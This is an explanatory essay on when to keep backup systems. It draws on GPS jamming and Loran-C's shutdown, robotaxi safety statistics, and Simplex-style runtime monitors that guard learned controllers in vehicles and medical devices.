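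Falling back on radar rather than a sextant is mostly sensible. Interference from a transmitter on land generally reaches only as far as its line of sight, so ships tend to meet it near coasts, where radar is more accurate than a sextant and works at night and in fog. Celestial navigation is most useful in mid-ocean, where jamming has so far been rare. The exception is open water that is within reach of a jammer but has no usable landmarks, which is where Gard's unnamed ship hit the coral.

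INTERTANKO recommends stopping when the crew cannot tell where they are in relation to nearby dangers, and suggests a safe anchorage if there is one. This advice has no counterpart in the chronometer's history. Stopping is often a safe state for a ship, but that depends on the surroundings. A tanker stopped in a busy strait during a war is still in the way of other ships and within range of missiles.

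### The backup that governments switched off

In January 2026, Iceland and thirteen coastal states of the Baltic and North Seas published an open letter, *The growing risks to maritime safety* (2026). They blamed Russia for growing interference in European waters and called for cooperation on ground-based radio navigation for when GNSS fails. Several of them had hosted such a system, Loran-C, until the end of 2015.

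The United States had closed its own Loran-C system earlier. The Coast Guard shut down most of the transmitters on 8 February 2010, and the government expected the closure to save about $190 million over five years. In May 2009, President Obama had called the system an obsolete programme that cost $35 million a year and had very few users left. The Coast Guard said that Loran-C had not been designed as a backup for GPS, and that ships could rely on other aids and procedures.

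The opponents of closing Loran-C included people who knew GPS well. The Transportation Department had warned in a 2001 study that GPS was vulnerable to interference. Bradford Parkinson, who had led the development of GPS, later chaired a panel that unanimously recommended upgrading Loran-C to eLoran and keeping it for 20 years as the national backup. The panel argued that Loran's powerful low-frequency signals were very hard to jam, and that whatever disabled the satellites was unlikely to also disable transmitters on land. The Department of Homeland Security announced in 2008 that it would adopt eLoran, but the next administration cancelled the plan. Less than three months after the shutdown, a demolition crew brought down the 411-metre mast at Port Clarence in Alaska.

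The Coast Guard's case against Loran-C was stronger than it looks now. The system the panel was defending was unfinished, and Loran-C as it stood in 2010 was accurate to about a quarter of a mile, which was good enough for the open sea but not for a harbour approach. The ships off Long Beach got by with other aids and procedures, much as the Coast Guard had said they could.

The British and Irish lighthouse authorities began an early service of eLoran, a land-based radio navigation system, for Dover and ports on the east coast in 2014. They ended it a year later because France and Norway had decided to shut down their transmitters. A receiver needs at least three stations to work out a position, and Britain had only one. In November 2025 the British government committed £71 million to developing eLoran again. In the United States, Congress passed a law in 2018 that called for a land-based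 backup for GPS timing within two years, but did not fund it.

On these figures, closing Loran-C may well have saved money. Keeping it running at $35 million a year would have cost the United States nearly $600 million by the end of 2026, not counting upgrades. Britain is spending much less, but on developing a system that would cover far less coastline. ESA has reported an estimate that a five-day loss of satellite navigation would cost Britain's ten largest ports £601 million, more than eight times what the government is spending on eLoran. A working eLoran would prevent only part of that loss, because it helps only ships that carry a receiver.

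A radio navigation system that has been shut down is slow to restore because ships need working receivers as well as transmitters. Once the signals stopped, shipowners had no reason to keep their receivers and manufacturers had no reason to make them, so new transmitters will be of little use until manufacturers make receivers again and shipowners install them. INTERTANKO can only advise its members to consider eLoran receivers "if they become available". If governments had kept the transmitters running, they would have paid every year for a service that few people used, but they would have had it when the jamming began.

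A sextant and a quartz clock cost far less to keep than a chain of radio masts, and the main expense is keeping crews practised in using them. Shipping companies were paying to restore that practice in November 2026, when the jamming had already begun. The US Navy had earlier resumed teaching navigation by the stars after dropping it.

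## When is a primary system reliable enough to drop the backup?

Dropping a backup makes sense once the average yearly losses it would prevent are smaller than its yearly cost. A reliable enough primary system can meet that test, but confirming that it does is much harder, because decades without a failure set only a loose upper limit on the failure rate and are a poor guide to attacks that nobody has tried yet.

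### The case for dropping it

A backup costs money every year but goes unused in most years, so budget officials see an expense with no visible benefit. In 2009 the White House included Loran-C among 121 proposed cuts and other savings, on the grounds that the country could not afford programmes that were "outdated, duplicative, ineffective, or wasteful". AVweb's *Obama Budget May Cut Loran-C* quotes the budget office's view that GPS had replaced it "with superior capabilities". That is a better argument against using Loran-C as the primary system than against keeping it as a backup, since every backup is duplicative and few work as well as the primary under normal conditions.

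The research organisation RAND later made a more careful version of the argument. In *Analyzing a More Resilient National Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Capability*, Mason, Bonomo and colleagues estimated what realistic threats to GPS would cost American civilian users and weighed possible backups against that cost. According to Inside GNSS's *Washington View*, they found the threats less dire than some had claimed and thought the money for a backup could go elsewhere. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the study, and the department's *Report on Positioning, Navigation* recommends leaving individual users to handle temporary outages by keeping a local backup or putting off work until GPS returns.

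According to GPS World, RAND did find that a federal network to back up GPS timing would probably be worth the money. The study covered only domestic, civilian uses, so a tanker in the Strait of Hormuz was outside its scope.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of automated driving with cameras alone. Most robotaxi developers have also used radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. These extra sensors work all the time instead of waiting in reserve, but the arguments for removing them are the same as for removing a backup. Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, quotes Musk's rule that "the best part is no part", since a part that isn't there costs nothing and can't fail. In 2019 a car from Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, might have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers. Tesla's cameras-only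 approach added perhaps $2,000 to the cost of a car.

Andrej Karpathy, who then directed Tesla's AI work, called lidar a "crutch" that gives a false sense of progress. Engineers who can rely on a second sensor have less reason to fix the weaknesses of the first.

A second sensor can also do harm. Futurism quotes Musk asking "which one wins?" if lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras. A navigator whose two chronometers disagree has the same problem. If a car relies on the wrong sensor, it may brake hard for an obstacle that does not exist and may be hit from behind.

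The evidence from Tesla's cars mostly goes against Musk, but it is not conclusive. Tesla stopped fitting radar in May 2021 and soon began disabling it in cars already on the road. A Washington Post investigation, summarised in InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*, reported that crashes and near misses then increased. The Post relied on interviews with former employees, test drivers and safety officials, which are weaker evidence than a count of crashes per mile. Miller also cites fatal crashes in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas drove into the sides of white lorries against a bright sky. But Tesla still fitted radar in those years, so having a second sensor did not guarantee safety. Miller's better example is a federal investigation, opened in October 2024, into four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

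Disagreement between sensors is also useful. A car whose lidar and cameras conflict can slow down until they agree, whereas a car with only cameras may not detect that glare has blinded them. Waymo has kept lidar, radar and cameras, and *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports that the company considers this combination the safest way to run a large robotaxi service, at least for now.

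### The break-even condition

These arguments all fit into one comparison. Keep the backup if:

yearly rate of primary failure × (loss without the backup − loss with it) > yearly cost of the backup + yearly cost of unnecessary switches

The difference in brackets is the avoidable loss. "Loss with it" must be an average that includes the times when the backup also fails or nobody remembers how to use it.

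Suppose the primary fails once in 1,000 years on average, and a working backup would avoid a loss of $50 million each time. The backup is then worth $50 million / 1,000 = $50,000 a year. Suppose it costs $20,000 a year to maintain and also takes over unnecessarily twice a year, at $10,000 a time. The total cost is $40,000 a year, so the backup is worth keeping, but only by $10,000 a year.

If the primary becomes ten times more reliable, the backup is worth only $5,000 a year and still costs $40,000, so the owner should drop it. Unnecessary switches matter more as the primary improves, because their rate depends on the monitor and stays the same while real failures become rarer. The backup takes over needlessly about 2,000 times for each real failure with the original primary, and about 20,000 times with the improved one.

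| Primary failures per year | Avoidable loss | Yearly value of the backup | Yearly cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $50 million | $50,000 | $40,000 | Keep |
| 0.0001 | $50 million | $5,000 | $40,000 | Drop |
| 0.0001 | $500 million | $50,000 | $40,000 | Keep |

The owner could also spend the money on the primary system. If $20,000 a year of extra maintenance cut the failure rate from 0.001 to 0.0001, it would prevent $45,000 a year in expected losses, a net gain of $25,000, compared with $10,000 for the backup. After the maintenance, the backup would no longer be worth having. This is the best argument for retiring the backup, and it works whenever engineers can achieve that much reliability and verify it.

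### When many users fail at once

In the last row of the table, a larger loss cancels out a tenfold gain in reliability. The loss can be larger when the primary system fails for many users at once.

If 1,000 ships have primary systems that each fail on average once in a thousand years, and the failures are independent, about one ship a year is in trouble, and tugs, rescuers and other ships can help it. If one event disables all 1,000 ships once in a thousand years, the average number of failures is the same, but there are not enough tugs, so each ship's loss is likely to be greater than if it had failed alone. An insurer that can pay $50 million every year may also be unable to pay $50 billion at once.

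A backup that many users share can fail when too many of them need it at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before they go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. The method had worked well in smaller outages, when fewer cars needed confirmation.

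Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross such junctions more decisively. In effect, it improved the primary system and relied less on the backup. That may well be right for power cuts, but an earthquake could also block roads and bring down mobile networks. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of robotaxis stopping together in a disaster.

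Joint failures are also a reason to doubt the Department of Homeland Security's advice to leave short outages to users. Shipowners who work out the break-even condition will count their own losses, but they have little reason to count the danger to other ships when their ship broadcasts a false position, or the cost to a port when it blocks the channel. Each owner could sensibly decide against a backup that would be worth buying for all of them together.

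### What a clean record proves

To use the break-even condition, someone has to know the failure rate, and the natural evidence is the primary's record. Suppose a system has come through *n* independent trials without a failure, each with the same chance *p* of failing. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

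(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Thirty years without a failure, counted as thirty trials, therefore rule out only rates above about one failure in ten years. The backup in the example breaks even at $40,000 ÷ $50 million, or 0.0008 failures a year. To justify dropping it on the primary system's record alone, the owner would need 3 ÷ 0.0008 = 3,750 years without a failure.

A fleet of 3,750 ships could accumulate those years in twelve months, but only if the ships' failures were independent. A war that jams every receiver in a region would affect all the ships there at once, so a peaceful year counts as one trial of that risk, no matter how many ships were at sea.

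Aircraft software has to meet a much higher standard. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses a typical requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. That implies an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Engineers testing a single copy could expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

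Finding and fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one experimental program and estimated that its programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. They concluded that engineers must either accept a lower standard or give up trying to prove the higher one by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels of reliability that engineers can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

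Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same statistics to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

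Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In March it was driving over 4 million miles a week, and at that rate it would have passed 275 million in early July. Driving the 8.8 billion miles at the same rate would still take about four decades.

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets, a reduction of 82%. The reduction is 95% for crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but that category does not count deaths separately, so it does not meet Kalra and Paddock's test of 275 million miles without a death. They expected a few million miles to be enough for injuries, and Waymo has driven far more than that.

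In an independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Crashes that a person would normally report to the police were 68% less frequent overall, though in Austin, where the sample was small, they were 4% more frequent. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies do not publish their mileage.

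Waymo's record doesn't show which of its backups it could do without, because the record covers the whole service, including the lidar, the radar and the system for confirming a car's decisions. To judge the cameras alone, Waymo would have to count how often the other parts corrected them and estimate what would have happened without those corrections. Similarly, GPS has a good record at sea partly because officers noticed odd positions and looked out of the window.

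The calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a mailing-list discussion quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo's cars have driven only on urban roads that the company had mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026), so their record is weak evidence of their safety on country lanes. The software also changes, and strictly the count should restart with every update. That is too severe for a minor update, but an update meant to fix a fault needs its own evidence.

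Waymo's cars had driven past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, and the company issued a software fix in late 2025. In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, began to investigate whether the fix had worked, as Chen (2026) reported in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so a driving mistake that the whole fleet may share had not shown up in its crash statistics.

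An attacker undermines the calculation more thoroughly. The break-even condition treats the failure rate as a fixed number, which is reasonable for a part that wears out, but under attack the rate depends on someone's decision. GPS's decades of good service, in mostly calm conditions, were no evidence about what Iran would do in a war. Dropping the backup can even raise the failure rate, because an enemy has more reason to jam GPS when ships have no other way to find their position.

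### Retirements that seem to have done no harm

Seafarers have given up many backups without obvious regret. One was the method of lunar distances, which gave Greenwich time without a clock. The moon moves across the stars by roughly its own width each hour. A navigator measured its angle from the sun or a star and looked up the Greenwich time listed for that angle in the almanac. An error of one minute of arc in the measurement made the ship's calculated position wrong by about 27 nautical miles at the equator. Once chronometers became affordable, the method served mainly as a check on them, and the British *Nautical Almanac* printed its last lunar-distance tables for 1906.

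The almanac dropped its lunar-distance tables decades before sailors could count on a radio time signal in every ocean. A ship with three chronometers could still spot a bad one, and a navigator could still work out a lunar distance, with more arithmetic, from the moon's position listed in the almanac.

Omega was a worldwide radio navigation system with eight powerful low-frequency stations, accurate to about two to four nautical miles. The United States and its partner countries switched it off on 30 September 1997, two years after GPS became fully operational. Loran-C still covered many coasts, and navigators could use a sextant in mid-ocean.

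"No harm" has the same limits as any other clean record. Twenty-nine years without a known disaster would be consistent with an average of about one every ten years. An Omega receiver might have warned the ship that hit coral in the Red Sea, but a sextant might have too, and it costs much less than Omega's eight transmitters.

After lunar distances and Omega went out of use, navigators still had other ways to find their position, and these did not all fail for the same reasons. But when governments closed Loran-C, no other long-range, land-based radio system replaced it, and the other satellite systems were vulnerable to the same kind of jamming as GPS.

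This difference enters the break-even condition as the avoidable loss. A backup prevents little extra loss when three others are ready, but a great deal when it is the last one. Dropping one backup therefore makes the remaining ones more valuable. If a shipping line drops four backups one after another and justifies each decision with figures from before it dropped any, dropping the fourth could be a mistake.

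### Arguing from one famous survivor

People choose the chronometer as an example because they remember it, so it is a biased sample. Suppose shipowners had kept 100 different backups over the years and five had proved their worth. Writers would tell the stories of those five and leave out the 95 that had cost money every year without proving useful, so readers would conclude that a backup is always worth keeping.

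A fair test would follow every backup in use when a better primary system arrived, whether its owners kept it or dropped it. For navigation, that would include lunar distances, Omega and the radio direction finder as well as Loran-C and the chronometer. The test would also have to allow for missing evidence, because there is seldom a record of which instrument would have saved a ship that vanished at sea.

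A single case can mislead, since dropping a backup would look safe to someone who studied only Omega and reckless to someone who studied only Loran-C. The chronometer is also an imperfect example of a backup that survived, because navies eventually replaced their mechanical ones with quartz. Its history shows that an organisation can keep a self-contained clock for decades at modest cost. But judging whether a backup is worth keeping requires both a failure rate and an estimate of the loss a backup would avoid, and the chronometer's history provides neither.

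## How does a simple fallback controller work beside a learned one?

A monitor checks many times a second whether the fallback controller could still keep the machine safe after the learned controller's next command. If it could, the monitor lets the command through. If not, the fallback takes over. This design, called the Simplex architecture, is attractive largely because nobody has to prove that the learned controller is reliable. Butler and Finelli's figures suggest that no feasible amount of testing could prove it.

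### One simple backup or several complex ones

Lui Sha (2001) argued for the design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Many engineers believed that software was more robust if several teams wrote different versions of it, because the teams were unlikely to make the same mistakes. Sha asked whether this still held when the teams had to share one budget.

University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's own, starts from three observations: complex software has more bugs, the last few bugs are the hardest to find, and every budget is finite. A formula captures the effect of complexity and effort:

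R = e^(−kCt/E)

R is the probability that a program runs for a time *t* without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and *k* is a constant.

Suppose one team spends the whole budget on a program for which kCt/E is 0.1. The program has a 90.5% chance of getting through its mission. If three teams split the budget, each has a third of the effort, and each program's chance falls to 74.1%. A machine that follows the majority needs at least two of the three to work, which happens 83.3% of the time, so the three versions together are less reliable than the single program.

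Suppose the engineers instead split the budget evenly between the complex program and one a tenth as complex, which does only what safety requires. The complex program then has an 81.9% chance of working without failure, and the simple one has a 98% chance. If the two fail independently and the machine always switches at the right moment, it is left without a working program 0.36% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the single program.

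The result of that calculation depends largely on assuming perfect switching. With perfect switching, even two equally complex programs would fail together only 3.3% of the time. But a simple fallback also makes good switching easier, because engineers can work out in advance which situations it can handle.

The Illinois slides illustrate the idea with a student, Joe, who has to write a program that sorts a list. Joe is sure to get a slow method right, which would earn a B, and has a 50% chance of getting a fast one right, which would earn an A. A wrong answer earns an F. Joe's program should run the fast method, check the result, and use the slow method if the check fails. Joe then has a 50% chance of an A and will otherwise get a B.

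Joe can check the list before handing it in. A car's monitor has to check each command in advance, because by the time the effect of a bad command is visible, the car may be unable to stop.

### The recoverable region and one control cycle

A machine can be safe now and still be certain to crash. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, which Sha supervised, gives the example of a car 3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 3 metres a second. The car has not hit anything yet, but at that speed it will hit the wall in one second.

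The monitor therefore needs a specification of the recoverable region, the set of situations from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the largest set of states that includes no unsafe state and that the machine never leaves while the fallback is in control. A state is everything needed to predict what the machine will do next, such as its position and speed. The region depends on what the particular fallback can do, so a car with better brakes has a larger one.

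Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the control cycle as a short algorithm:

1. The sensors measure the machine's current state.
2. The learned controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor uses a model of the machine to predict its state one cycle later if it carries out the command.
4. If the predicted state is inside the recoverable region, the monitor passes the command on.
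5. If the predicted state is outside, the monitor discards the command and sends the fallback's command instead.

A machine that starts a cycle inside the region also ends it inside. If the monitor approves the learned controller's command, it has already checked that the command keeps the machine inside. If it sends the fallback's command instead, the machine stays inside by the definition of the region. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

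This argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so engineers should be able to retrain or replace it without repeating the proof. In one of the first Simplex prototypes, which balanced a rod on a moving cart, developers could load untested controllers while the system was running without the rod falling over. But *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that one widely used way of certifying such systems makes the safety proof depend on the learned controller.

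### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback simply brakes at 5 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres

The monitor cannot wait until the gap is 40 metres. It checks every 0.1 seconds, and the learned controller may accelerate at 2 m/s² until the next check. In that time the car covers 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s, from which it needs another 40.8 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch when the gap is about 42.8 metres. The distance grows quickly if the monitor checks less often:

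| Time between checks | Distance covered before the next check | Distance then needed to stop | Gap at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 2.0 m | 40.8 m | 42.8 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 10.3 m | 44.1 m | 54.4 m |
| 1 second | 21.0 m | 48.4 m | 69.4 m |

### Switching too late or too early

A monitor that only compares the current gap with 40 metres, without accounting for the car's motion during the next cycle, switches to the fallback controller too late. At a gap of 41 metres, it lets the car accelerate for one more cycle. The gap shrinks to 39 metres, but the car now needs 40.8 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 4.3 m/s (15 km/h) despite full braking.

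An error in the model can be much worse. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², a monitor that switches at 42.8 metres lets the car hit the obstacle at 13.6 m/s (49 km/h). Similarly, *L1Simplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2013) explains that Simplex copes with software failures but stops working when a physical failure changes how the machine responds. A later design by the same three, *RSimplex* (2018), handles some physical failures too.

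The engineers could set the monitor to wet-road braking at all times. It would then switch at 83.6 metres, and the car would be slower on dry roads too. Suppose fog limits the car's view to 50 metres and the monitor allows for a possible obstacle just beyond. On a dry road, a monitor set to the true braking force lets the car hold 21.9 m/s. The wet-road setting allows only 15.6 m/s, 29% slower.

Needless interventions can also reduce safety if people respond by switching the system off. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that pulls F-16 fighters up when they are about to hit the ground. During its development, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Engineers had asked test pilots to dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, and concluded from the results that pilots would not regard an automatic pull-up as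 a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to avoid the ground. A lift door can be set to reopen far more readily, because closing on someone is much worse than reopening for no reason.

A fallback that can recover from more situations eases this trade-off, because it lets the monitor wait longer. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing design methods for setting no deadline by which the fallback must get the machine back on course. With their own method, they aim to meet such a deadline and enlarge the safe region.

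### Changing a command as little as possible

The car in the example goes from accelerating to full braking in a tenth of a second. Passengers would dislike that, and if the monitor returns control too soon, the car may switch rapidly between accelerating and braking. A barrier filter is gentler because it changes the learned controller's command only as much as safety requires.

The filter uses a function *h* that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the car, *h* can be the spare distance, which is the gap minus the distance needed to stop. The control barrier condition limits how fast *h* may fall:

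rate of change of *h* ≥ −α(*h*)

Engineers choose the function α, which must be zero when *h* is zero and rise as *h* rises. The car may therefore use up its spare distance quickly when it has plenty, but must use it more slowly as it nears the edge, and may not use any at the edge. A machine that starts inside the region and always meets the condition cannot leave it.

For a machine whose state *x* changes at the rate f(*x*) + g(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command, engineers write the condition as:

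L_f h(*x*) + L_g h(*x*) *u* + α(h(*x*)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which *h* would change with the command at zero, and the second is the command's effect on that rate. In every cycle, the filter finds the command that meets this condition and is closest to the learned controller's output.

In the car's case, the gap closes at the speed *v*, and an acceleration *a* lengthens the stopping distance at a rate of *va*/5. If the engineers choose α(*h*) = 0.5*h*, the condition becomes:

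*a* ≤ 5 × (0.5*h*/*v* − 1)

The table shows what happens at 20 m/s when the learned controller asks for an acceleration of 2 m/s². Negative numbers mean braking.

| Gap | Spare distance *h* | Barrier filter | Simplex switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | +2 | +2 |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | +2 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 | +2 |
| 42 m | 2 m | −4.75 | −5 |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 | −5 |

The filter acts earlier and more smoothly. Engineers can make it act later by choosing a steeper α. With 2*h* instead of 0.5*h*, it would not change the acceleration until the gap fell to 54 metres.

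A filter of this type needs no separate fallback controller as long as some available command always meets the condition. It still depends on full braking, because the stopping distance in *h* is calculated for full braking. Finding a suitable *h* is easy for a car on a straight road but hard for a machine with many moving parts. If engineers choose *h* badly, there may be times when no command meets the condition, and Hobbs and colleagues advise keeping a backup controller for that case.

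### Handing control back after retraining

In the earliest Simplex designs, the fallback stayed in control after taking over until someone re-enabled the other controller. Neural Simplex, by Phan and colleagues, trains the learned controller while the fallback is in control and hands control back automatically.

While the fallback runs the machine, the learned controller keeps proposing commands, which the machine doesn't carry out. A simulation predicts where each command would have led, and the training penalises any that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable region. The monitor returns control to the learned controller once the machine is well inside the region, or once a simulation shows that the fallback will not have to take over again soon.

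The penalty was essential, because a learned controller may keep issuing dangerous commands if its training doesn't penalize them. In a separate experiment with a balancing rod, Phan and colleagues replaced each dangerous command with the fallback's command and trained the controller on the replacement. That controller issued a dangerous command in all 1,000 test runs. Controllers trained on their own dangerous commands, with a penalty attached, issued none in 1,000 runs.

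The main case study was a small simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. Its top speed was 0.8 m/s, from which it could stop in 20 centimetres. The fallback braked to a halt, turned to a safe heading picked at random, and moved off again. It had to take over in 456 of 10,000 runs and was in control for 70,974 time steps, each of which produced one training update. Phan and colleagues then tested the learned controller on its own, from the same 1,000 starting points before and after retraining:

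| Outcome | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Proposed a command that called for the fallback | 100 | 8 |

Continuing the original training for another 3 million steps helped much less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover got into. The retrained controller still needed rescuing in 8 runs out of 1,000. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, and in other layouts the controller did well but not perfectly.

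The second case study was an artificial pancreas, which measures the blood sugar of a person with diabetes and pumps in insulin. A controller cannot take back an excessive dose, so the fallback can only turn the pump off, and the monitor has to act before the dose goes in. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the learned controller. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When they tested the learned controller alone from 1,000 starting points, it reached an unrecoverable state every time before retraining and never afterwards.

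After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the same rule that applied to ships and driverless cars. The proof also covers only the danger of blood sugar falling too low. Like the boiler in January, the pump can safely stay off only for a while, because blood sugar will eventually rise too high.

### Checking the backup's plan instead of the backup

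So far the fallback has had to be simple enough to verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops that requirement. Its backup controller can be complicated, even another neural network, and it can be wrong, because the monitor checks each plan the backup produces instead of relying on a proof about the controller itself.

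In each cycle, the backup controller makes a plan that starts with the learned controller's command and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely, such as standing still. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the machine carries out the learned controller's command and the monitor stores the rest of the plan. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the machine continues with the plan stored earlier.

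Each plan for the car is to follow the learned controller for 0.1 seconds and then brake to a stop. When the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 50 metres, a plan that begins with acceleration needs 42.8 metres, so the monitor accepts it. If a later plan needs more room than the car has, the monitor rejects it and the car follows the stored plan, whose next command is to brake.

Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever either controller does, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. A monitor that rejected every plan would also meet that condition, so they further prove that a good learned controller keeps control if the backup and the monitor work as well as possible.

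In tests of the design, simulated F-16s started evenly spaced around a circle and flew straight towards the opposite side. The backup used neural networks that compress a collision-avoidance system for drones. Engineers had analysed that system mostly for encounters between two aircraft. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet (457 metres), three times the distance that counts as a near miss.

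| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The networks alone kept four aircraft safe but sent them on much longer detours than necessary. With fifteen aircraft, Black-Box Simplex produced a traffic pattern like a roundabout without being programmed to.

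The drawback is computing time. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If one processor handled fifteen aircraft in turn, it would run less than four times faster than real time, so in the two seconds between decisions it could look about seven seconds ahead. Crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes, so a real system would need a faster simulation or many processors. A group of seven small robots, with much simpler motion, needed far less computing. The check took about two milliseconds, even with allowances for sensor errors or disturbances.

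| Design | What the machine does near the edge of safety | What engineers must have in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Obeys the fallback | A fallback with a proven recoverable region |
| Barrier filter | Obeys an adjusted command | A function *h*, and a command that always meets the condition |
| Neural Simplex | Obeys the fallback while the learned controller retrains | The same as Simplex, plus a simulation for training |
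| Black-Box Simplex | Follows the last safe plan | A first safe plan, and a monitor fast enough to check new ones |

All four also need a good model of the machine and accurate sensors. Crenshaw notes that Simplex could not have kept the balancing rod upright if a sensor had been faulty.

### The navigator as monitor

A ship's chronometer had no automatic monitor, so the officer on watch compared the electronic position with the radar, the depth or the stars, and decided when to stop trusting that position. Nobody was making that comparison on the *Rosco Poplar*, the bulk carrier that nearly hit a reef.

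The calculation for the braking car also applies to a ship. At 11.3 knots, the speed of the ship that hit coral in the Red Sea, a ship travels 45 nautical miles between checks if an officer checks its position every four hours. If the electronic position might be wrong, the ship needs at least that much clear water around it. A car's monitor has to check thousands of times more often, which is too often for a person.

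The comparison is limited because a Simplex monitor checks whether a command is safe, taking the machine's position as known, while the officer is unsure of the ship's position. The basic Simplex design does not address that uncertainty. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the method to perception, the part of a system that works out what is around it.

An officer also thinks about the whole voyage. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing filters for driverless cars mainly guard against immediate dangers, such as colliding or leaving the road. A car could pass all of those checks and still take a route that keeps it from finishing its trip.

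### Where the method stands with foundation models

Foundation models are large models, such as those behind chatbots, that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Engineers now put them into vehicles and robots. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026), proposes that these models not control a machine directly. They would help interpret the scene, draft safety rules and suggest plans, and other software would check their output wherever it could. While the machine runs, a Simplex layer with a monitor and a verified controller would be ready to intervene.

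The agenda describes what researchers should build, and much of it does not exist yet. Zheng and colleagues also warn that errors in perception carry over into the description of the world that later checks rely on. If the perception system wrongly reports a clear road, the monitor will approve acceleration, however carefully engineers have verified its braking formula.

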